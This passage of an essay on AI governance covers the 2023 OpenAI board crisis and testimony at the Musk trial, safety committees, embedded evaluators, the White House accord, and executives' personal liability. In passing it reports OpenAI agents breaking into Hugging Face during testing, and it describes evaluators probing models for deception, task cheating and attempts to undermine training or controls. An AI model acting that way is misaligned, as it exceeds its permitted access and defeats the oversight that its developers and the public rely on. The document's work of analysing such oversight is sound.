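The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. Altman then rejoined the board.

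### What the witnesses said

More details emerged in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in California. Musk, a co-founder, accused them of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given about $38 million.

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty, rather than on any single event. Toner had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised that nobody had told the board, because she was used to the directors not being well informed.

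McCauley described in recorded testimony how little she had come to trust Altman. Toner, McCauley and other witnesses also said he resisted the board's oversight, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Shivon Zilis, an earlier director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence deserves less weight, but on this point it agrees with Toner's.

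Sutskever had weighed his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He told the court he had gathered evidence of what he saw as a pattern of deception. He called his later signature on the staff letter a "Hail Mary" to save the company from destruction.

Murati was just as divided. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, set executives against each other and sometimes deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Toner said that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the board's decision (*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Yet Murati wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she thought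 OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". When Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise. He said the directors had given him almost no reason beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). He denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes.

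The witnesses against Altman had different interests, which makes their testimony stronger. Murati now runs a rival company, but Sutskever still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, so he had a financial reason to protect its chief executive. Their testimony is strong evidence that several of the people who worked most closely with Altman distrusted him, but weaker evidence that any particular statement of his was a lie, since people also contradict themselves through haste or a change of mind.

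### Which steps the board missed

The directors had the power to judge Altman and impose consequences, but they were much weaker at the earlier steps of gathering information and questioning him. They depended on Altman for information, and when they stopped trusting him they had to rely on documents from two of his subordinates. If Altman's account is right, nobody gave him a chance to answer the accusations before the vote.

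In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the directors kept their plans secret because they were sure Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he got any hint of what was coming. Events suggest they were right about his influence. But the secrecy also meant that staff learned of the decision with no way of understanding it. The directors did not give them a detailed account that weekend, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a one-sentence accusation.

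Even the staff letter is poor evidence of what employees thought of Altman. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed it because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The letter had more than 700 signatures, and the directors could not have known how many people had signed for reasons like hers.

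The OpenAI board's vote to dismiss Sam Altman was legally valid, but it could not make employees stay, and the directors had not planned for them to leave too. When a company in an older industry dismisses its chief executive, it keeps its factories. OpenAI's researchers could have taken most of what made the company valuable with them, and Microsoft had the computers and money to employ them.

### A trial that left the question open

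On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

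Even if Musk had sued earlier, the case would not have produced a ruling on the events of November 2023. His claims concerned a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the court admitted testimony about Altman's honesty largely because it affected how much the jury should believe him. Altman was right to say he had won, but the result did not clear him of his former colleagues' accusations.

The court nevertheless managed the first two steps better than the board had. Altman had to testify for about four hours, and a hostile lawyer could put the accusations to him one by one. But the public learned what it did because Musk, who was very rich and owned a competitor, had a reason to sue. He asked for Altman's removal and $150 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm.

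### What the boards can do now

OpenAI has kept a safety and security committee at the OpenAI Foundation. The committee oversees safety at both the Foundation and the company, and can require changes up to and including halting a release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings as an observer.

This is a better design than the board had in 2023, because the committee can hold back a model instead of having to choose between dismissing the chief executive and doing nothing. However, the power to halt a release comes too late to stop harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The committee also needs to hear about problems in time. In July the leaders who handled the first security incident did not know what another team had seen in May, so they could not have told the committee about it.

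The committee is also close to the people it checks, because most of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed, put their case in a letter to the company's safety committees. Their choice suggests that staff regard the committees as a real forum, but it does not show whether the members are willing to overrule Altman.

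Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or order him to delay a release. The Trust cannot halt a release itself. Its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, so they would not lose money from a delay. But the directors they elect work under a chair, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat their board, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust through a formal procedure. The procedure may be fairer to employees, who know the company well, and it protects Anthropic from foolish trustees. But it also makes the trust weakest in disputes where the founders and staff agree and outsiders bear the risk.

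Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026 while the trust was in place. The trustees may have agreed with the reasons, or may have had little influence. The public cannot tell, because the trustees do not have to explain themselves to anyone outside.

Directors at Meta and SpaceX can question Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, but they cannot remove either man against his will, because each controls enough votes at his company to replace them.

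### Evaluators with desks in the building

Until recently, outsiders had seen only what companies chose to send them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore chose to let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. It thinks evaluators should hold no shares in a company they assess.

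Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as colleagues. It compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

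Three weeks later METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states at the start that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it could not discuss.

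Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. That requires less trust than relying on Anthropic's own judgement, and because of the disclosure, readers know they are doing it. This subject was also about the hardest to be open about, because nearly everything that explains how a company speeds up its research is useful to its rivals. A report on an accident might have to leave out much less. But METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so outside experts would want to see it.

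OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with its own scope. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine training or controls, whether their own or their successors'. Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. Transluce will have six weeks to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

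Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, and finds it telling that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting the White House accord, a different and weaker commitment.

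EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had limited its access so much that it might not be able to establish whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would catch them. OpenAI may have good security reasons for the limits, particularly after somebody planted a recording device in its offices. But an assessment that finds nothing because the assessors could not look in the right place might reassure people who read only the headline. The best protection against that is Apollo's right to describe the limits of its assessment, which it has now used.

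Evaluators at both companies can inform themselves, ask questions and publish a judgement, but they cannot stop anything themselves. Bovens would not object to that in principle, since auditors often depend on parliaments to act. But no regulator stands ready to take up METR's reports as a parliament takes up an auditor's. The companies also agreed to the evaluations voluntarily, and either could let an agreement lapse. Staff may be cautious too, after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says it was because of how he communicated with METR.

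### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he prefers to artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

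1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff have repaired any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls.
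4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement, and it is a sensible way to organise a company internally. If OpenAI had applied the second layer in June, a separate team might have noticed that nobody was running the monitoring software on the company's tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

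The accord has no stated penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a constitution usually gives somebody the power to enforce it. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* adds that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reports.

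Zuckerberg explained that the accord's auditors would report to the companies' boards, which is its main weakness. At Meta, the reports would end with directors whom he can replace. An independent committee might still embarrass him by resigning, but he would remain in charge. At OpenAI, which already had a safety committee, the accord adds little apart from the outside evaluators.

The government can impose severe penalties, as it did on Anthropic with June's export ban and the company's exclusion from Pentagon contracts. But Anthropic did not know beforehand in either case what safety standard it had to meet. The accord sets an agreed standard but no consequences for failing to meet it.

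| Body | How it learns what happened | Who hears its judgement | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Mostly from the company | The company's leaders | Halt a release |
| Anthropic's trust | From the company and its directors | The directors | Replace most of the directors, unless founders and staff overrule it |
| METR at Anthropic | Access like a risk employee's | The public, after redactions | Publish |
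| OpenAI's four assessors | Access within an agreed scope | The public, after redactions and possible delays | Publish |
| Board committees under the accord | Reports from staff and auditors | The company's leaders | Make sure faults are repaired, with no penalty if they fail |

The bodies that can act against a chief executive get most of their information from the company and report back to it. A simple improvement would be to connect them with the bodies that investigate independently and tell the public what they find but have no power to act. For example, METR could have the right to take a serious finding straight to the trust, and the trustees could be required to answer in writing by a fixed date.

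### Who can say no

Rikard Rosenbacke and three co-authors go further in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while that can still make a difference, and they want those people to answer for failing to do so. They ask every company that builds, funds or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

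- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A good answer to each question must name a person, give the date the arrangement began, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stop that the company has used or tested under outside observation. A company that has never tested its stop should say so. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, since a count of stops could reflect either good supervision or careless preparation.

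These demands would be easy to meet and hard to fake with general statements such as "We have robust governance", which contains no name, date or number. The demand for a test is the best of them, because an observed practice run might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's kill switch before the company needed it in September.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want evaluators to become supervisors. They point out that Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners omits three things: the bank cannot stop paying its supervisor out of annoyance, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and there is a power to act at the top. They propose a fund to which all the companies contribute and a contract that lets the supervisor block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. Before the United States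 had a central bank, New York's banks accepted similar supervision from their clearing house, which examined members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them.

For the third question, companies would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. These figures are meant to show whether a company starts on the next model while serious questions about the last one are still open. They don't measure safety, since a long review can be a bad one. OpenAI's staff took about two months to understand what they had first seen in May. If a new model arrives every two months, a check that takes that long won't finish before the next one arrives.

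The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which its proposers admit. A company could withdraw from the contract when it most needed supervising, so they expect the arrangement will eventually require a law. They support it with fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the jury, but they chose the examples, and a list of mechanisms that survived cannot show how often such mechanisms fail. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which gives them an interest in the idea. They also hope that customers and investors will reward companies that answer well, but investors have so far put a record sum into Anthropic without demanding that any outsider be able to stop it.

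The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023 exposes a gap in the test. The directors could have answered with four names, a date and the number one, and they had certainly used their power to stop him, but the dismissal lasted four days. A company should therefore also say who would run the project the day after someone said no, whether staff would accept the decision, and who could reverse it. The three questions partly cover this by including whether a stop would hold if competitors carried on, but in 2023 the pressure came first from inside the company.

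### Whether safety should depend on character

The usual objection to focusing on finding a more trustworthy leader is that safety should not depend on anyone's character. Outsiders cannot measure character, good people change under pressure, and a sincere leader can be badly wrong. Toner, Murati and Sutskever had worked with Altman for years between them, and all were witnesses in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, yet it did not settle whether he had deceived them. The public, which has met none of these people, cannot be expected to judge better. Leaders also leave, and a careful chief executive's successor may be quite different.

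But formal powers only work if people act on them. Switzerland's financial regulator had wide powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years. It used many of the milder ones but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as a warning that supervisors must use the powers they have. OpenAI's directors were willing to act that same year, but they failed because the people they needed would not cooperate.

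A leader's honesty also affects how well formal checks work. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten of the releases a chief executive approves is reckless, and that her board would stop half of the reckless ones it knew about. If she tells the directors everything, 5% of the releases she approves are reckless and go ahead. If she conceals half of the reckless ones, the figure rises to 7.5%. A board that relies on the chief executive for its information is therefore least able to restrain a dishonest one, who most needs restraining. The board depends on her much less if an embedded evaluator can read the test logs without asking her, and this is a stronger reason to have embedded evaluators than anything they publish.

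The claim about character is right as a rule for design if it means that no single person's virtue should be decisive. But rules still depend on virtue, because every check moves part of the burden from the leader to somebody else, and it is useful to ask how much courage that person will need.

Good rules can reduce the courage needed to object. Before a rocket launch, controllers ask each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the countdown, so an engineer with doubts does not have to win an argument. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. Such rules fail if a manager can find a more agreeable person, as happened when Allan McDonald refused to sign the recommendation to launch *Challenger* and a vice-president signed in his place. The right to say no therefore has to belong to someone the leader cannot quickly replace.

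A board can prepare for the possibility of having to overrule a founder. Directors can agree in advance on who would take over, keep a written record of their questions and the founder's answers, and decide how much of that record they could show staff within hours of acting. They can also look for powers short of dismissal. OpenAI's directors were independent and had a legal right to act, but their chosen replacement was not committed to the decision, and they had no explanation ready that 770 worried employees would accept.

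## Personal legal liability for executives

A board can remove a chief executive, as OpenAI's did for four days, but only the law can fine executives, ban them from an industry or imprison them, and it seldom does. The company usually pays for its own misconduct, at its shareholders' expense. American food law, Delaware company law and British banking law all allow exceptions, and they differ most in what an executive must have known to be liable.

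### Conviction without knowledge

John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American food chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In 1971 FDA inspectors found rat and mouse droppings in the Baltimore warehouse. When they returned in March 1972, the building was cleaner, but rodents had still got into some of the food. The government charged Acme and Park with five violations of food law. Acme pleaded guilty. Park said that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more useful than they were already doing.

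In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury's conviction of a company executive under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The prosecution must prove that the company broke the law, that the executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. It does not have to prove that he knew about the violation. The doctrine dates from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a case against the head of a firm that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The Court reasoned that people cannot protect themselves against bad food and medicine, so the burden should fall on those who can protect them.

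An executive may argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he offers evidence of this, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The Court remarked that a president might be unable to control daily conditions in 874 shops and still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean. Park had also been told, in the letter about Philadelphia, that his system of delegation was failing, so the doctrine was less harsh on him than it sounds. Three dissenting justices accepted that an executive should answer for negligence, but objected that the trial judge had in effect told the jurors to convict Park if they concluded that he was guilty.

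Park could have gone to prison for a year, but the court fined him $50 on each count, or $250 in all. Later sentences have sometimes been heavier. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran an egg company in Iowa, to three months each in prison over a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors did not claim that either man had known the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine works only where a legislature has made the dangerous condition itself an offence, as it has with contaminated food. No American statute makes it an offence for a company to release an AI model without enough testing.

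### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Under Delaware company law, which governs Anthropic, OpenAI and many other companies, an accuser must prove much more. Directors have a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up and heed a system for reporting serious risks. The duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company whose staff had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. Shareholders can claim either that the directors made no real attempt to create such a system or that they ignored its warnings, known as red flags. In both cases, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty and were not merely careless.

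Judges dismissed nearly all claims that directors had failed in their duty of oversight until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died, and the recall nearly bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had complied with food regulations. Delaware's Supreme Court replied that nominal compliance did not show that the board itself had any system for monitoring food safety. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the law firm Jones Day did not consider the ruling a major change, since the directors' duty was still to make a genuine attempt at oversight.

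Boeing's directors faced the same claim after the two 737 MAX crashes. In September 2021 a judge let the suit go ahead because the complaint alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. Two months later the parties settled for $237.5 million. One of the lead plaintiffs called it Delaware's largest settlement of an oversight case, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). The directors' insurers, not the directors, paid the money, and it went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, according to Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action* (2021). Relatives of the people who died had to bring their own claims. Boeing also agreed to change how it oversees safety. Neither the company nor the directors admitted wrongdoing, according to Chicago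 Journal's *Insurers for Boeing directors settle lawsuits from 737 Max crashes*.

In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight from directors to officers, on whom directors depend for information, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of personnel, of consciously ignoring red flags about sexual harassment. By the same reasoning, shareholders of an AI company could sue a head of security who suppressed a warning about its models.

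Five weeks later the same judge dismissed the whole suit, including the claim against Fairhurst. The board decides whether to sue an officer, and shareholders can take over that decision only if they show that the directors could not decide fairly. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) suggests that the dismissal leaves the weight of the January ruling in doubt. The dismissal also means that a board can usually protect its chief executive from such a suit if it wants to.

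### Named duties in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators could rarely show which banker was responsible for a disastrous decision, because committees had made so many of those decisions. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior executives had "promptly donned the blindfolds" because they knew nobody would punish them for what they could not see.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. It settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must file a statement of that person's responsibilities. If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulator has to prove that the manager was responsible for that part of the business and did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament first planned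 to make managers prove their innocence, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

Regulators can impose an unlimited fine, a public reprimand or a ban from the industry. A separate criminal offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager who knowingly risks a bank's collapse, behaves far below the expected standard and causes the bank to fail. Nobody has yet gone to prison for this offence.

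The regulators have punished few people, and the fines have been modest. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as a whistleblower's. A 2023 case is more like an AI release. The regulators fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to check a supplier's assurance that it was ready for the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system. After the move, many customers could not use their accounts properly, and the regulators fined the bank itself £48.65 million.

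The regime may improve managers' behaviour even with few fines, because their duties are written down. In a survey that the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators, published in 2020, nearly all the firms that replied said the regime had improved behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this.

The table shows how each rule would apply to the three chief executives who approved a model with a dangerous flaw, if the company had broken a law and the rule covered AI. Ames's staff lied to her about the tests, Bell never asked about them, and Cole had told her deputies to keep bad results from her.

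| Rule | What the accuser must prove about the executive | Penalty | Whom it would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer | She had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not | Fine or prison | Bell and Cole, and Ames unless the lies left her powerless |
| Delaware duty of oversight | She knowingly failed to set up reporting or ignored its warnings | Damages, paid to the company | Probably only Cole |
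| Senior Managers Regime | She did not take reasonable steps | Fine, reprimand or ban | Bell and Cole |

Of the three rules, the British one comes closest to the earlier judgement of who deserves blame. Under the American food rule, a court may convict someone who did nothing wrong, and the Delaware rule excuses a chief executive who never asked questions.

### When misconduct pays

Whether such rules change behaviour depends on how likely a penalty is as well as how large. In the simplest model, misconduct pays when:

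gain > probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

In the earlier invented example of Friedman's executive, an early release earns the company $100 million but may later lead to a $1 billion penalty. The release is profitable on average unless the chance of the penalty is above 10%, so if the chance is 5%, the company still expects to profit.

The company's chief executive owns 1% of its shares and will get a $2 million bonus if the model comes out this quarter, so she gains $3 million from releasing early. If the company has to pay, her shares lose $10 million, but the chance of that is 5%, so her expected loss is only $500,000. If she would also face a ban from the industry that cost her $40 million in future pay, her expected loss would rise to $2.5 million, which is still less than her gain. But if an evaluator with access to the company's records raised the chance of a penalty to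 20%, she would expect to lose $10 million and the company $200 million, so neither would profit from releasing early.

Real executives do not calculate like this, and many would give up far more than $3 million to avoid any risk of prison. But the example shows why a penalty that deters a company may not deter the person who runs it. A fine that would frighten a hired manager would also barely affect a founder with billions of dollars, while a ban would take away the company she built.

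### DuPont and C8

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, did this calculation for a decision at the chemical company DuPont. DuPont made Teflon at a plant in West Virginia using a chemical called PFOA, or C8. By 1984 its staff knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. They had monitored the babies of seven workers exposed to it, and two of the babies had birth defects. That year DuPont also found C8 in local tap water.

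In May the heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using it. DuPont carried on as before and more than doubled production.

An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in total in 1984 dollars. Shapira and Zingales estimate the harm to the health of the 70,000 people living nearby at $369 million, excluding environmental damage, so burning the waste would clearly have been worthwhile for society.

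Spending $19 million to avoid future penalties may not have been worthwhile for DuPont's shareholders. The company eventually paid about $1.1 billion in known fines and settlements, but most of it in 2005 and 2017. Money due far in the future is worth less today because a company can invest it in the meantime. Discounted at 9.8% a year, the return on safe government debt in 1984, the payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the meeting. The $670 million settlement of 2017 accounted for about $31 million of that. The spending would have made financial sense only if the chance of the $100 million penalty was above 19%.

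Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives thought the chance was that high. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks late, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. The C8 case became public partly by luck. A farming family's cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, and the family found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files.

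No document records how likely the executives thought they were to be caught, and the calculation leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. Shapira and Zingales also say the files contain no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to harm anyone. The memo of the meeting recorded a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure, but the memo omitted important findings. Even so, the executives could have paid for more research into the danger and chose not to.

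The executives personally risked even less than the company. By 2003, when the press began to take a serious interest, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched newspaper archives for the executives who had sent or received the documents. They found only one in coverage of the scandal, the chief medical officer, who was not in the group that had overruled the scientists.

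Delay would protect AI executives less after a cyberattack, because victims notice within days or weeks. Slow, scattered harms, such as a chatbot's effect on its users' mental health, are more like C8.

### What AI law reaches in December 2026

California's SB 53 puts its duties on the developer. Only the state attorney general can sue over a violation, and the company pays the fine. In the example above, the maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, would remove only 1% of the gain from an early release.

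New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required each developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, which resembles the British regime. But the fine applied only to the developer, so the designated staff would have faced no personal penalty.

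Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which will also require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This duty, too, falls on the company, but it may still matter to executives because audits make it more likely that someone will discover a violation.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers, rather than their chief executives, liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties.

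Even the liability of companies is unsettled. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether a company should pay for any harm its AI agents cause, or only when it failed to take reasonable precautions. Courts may also have to divide the blame among the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task.

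Executives can still be personally liable under general laws. Those who lie to investors can go to prison, and those who personally take part in a wrongful act can be liable to its victims. SB 53 may also strengthen oversight claims in Delaware. Judges there have been reluctant to hold directors responsible for business risks, but more willing when the company broke the law. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to violate its own safety framework, so a board that ignores such a violation is now ignoring a breach of law. The law also requires quarterly briefings on whistleblowers' reports, which could supply the red flags that directors are accused of ignoring.

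### An investor's case for personal liability

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), Giorgos Tsetis argues that these laws leave out the people who matter most. Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, a hair-growth supplement company, and invests in Anthropic and xAI. He discloses these investments and says he wants the companies to succeed.

He argues from his own experience of being legally responsible for the safety of a product that people swallowed, which he says kept him awake at night. He had a checklist of what to test, but personal liability made him worry about what it left out, insist on hearing about problems early and accept delays that cost money. AI leaders, by contrast, can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone while risking nothing themselves, and a fine on the company is "just another line item". AI is also harder to avoid than a supplement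 once it is part of hospitals and power grids.

Tsetis wants penalties for leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

He expects liability to build consumer trust, which would make his shares more valuable, and as an investor he would not face a penalty himself. But a stricter law could also slow the companies he has invested in, so the proposal does not simply serve his financial interest. The evidence is weaker than the argument, since it consists of one founder's account of his own good conduct.

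He is wrong that no law yet makes AI leaders personally accountable, though the statutes written for AI contain almost nothing that does. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all said publicly that AI poses serious risks, and all of them release it. If his test were read literally, they would fail it for being candid, while a leader who had always denied the danger would pass. A better test would be whether a leader had released a model knowing that it failed the company's published safety standard.

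Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) raises the broader possibility of prosecuting executives whenever an autonomous system they created commits a cyberattack or other unlawful act. That would have exposed the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to charges within a few months of one another, however careful each had been. Tsetis's version is fairer because it makes liability depend on what the leader did.

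### Scapegoats and hidden bad news

If the law punishes individuals, a company has a reason to appoint someone to take the blame. It could hire a head of AI compliance who has a senior title but no power to stop a launch. At TSB, the regulator fined the chief information officer but not the chief executive.

Existing rules partly prevent companies from shifting liability onto employees who lack real authority. Under the responsible officer doctrine, a compliance officer who had no power to stop the launch would not be liable, so prosecutors would have to pursue someone more senior. British regulators can refuse to approve someone who is too junior for the job. An AI law could go further and assign the decision to release a model to the chief executive by title, who could take advice on it but not delegate it.

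Others may share the fault even when only one person is named. Shapira and Zingales note that criminal intent is hard to prove when knowledge is scattered among many employees, as it was among the five contributors to the AI release. A rule that holds leaders liable because of their position avoids that difficulty, but it will sometimes punish a leader who bore only a modest share of the fault. This is easier to justify when the penalty is a fine or a ban than when it is prison.

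Harsher penalties can also give companies a reason to avoid information about harm. After DuPont's lawyers recognised C8 as the company's "number one legal issue", one of them ran workshops on what employees should not write down. Executives also decided to do no further studies until someone sued. Shapira and Zingales therefore warn that higher penalties alone may lead companies to hide more. An AI company could similarly drop any test whose result might later help convict its chief executive.

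Tsetis says that liability made bad news reach him sooner, but this may depend on the kind of liability. American law regulates supplements as food, so he worked under the rule under which Park was convicted, and ignorance would not have protected him. His proposal for AI would mostly punish leaders for what they know, which would give them a reason to know less. Requiring leaders to take reasonable steps would be safer, because a leader who avoided seeing test results would not meet that standard.

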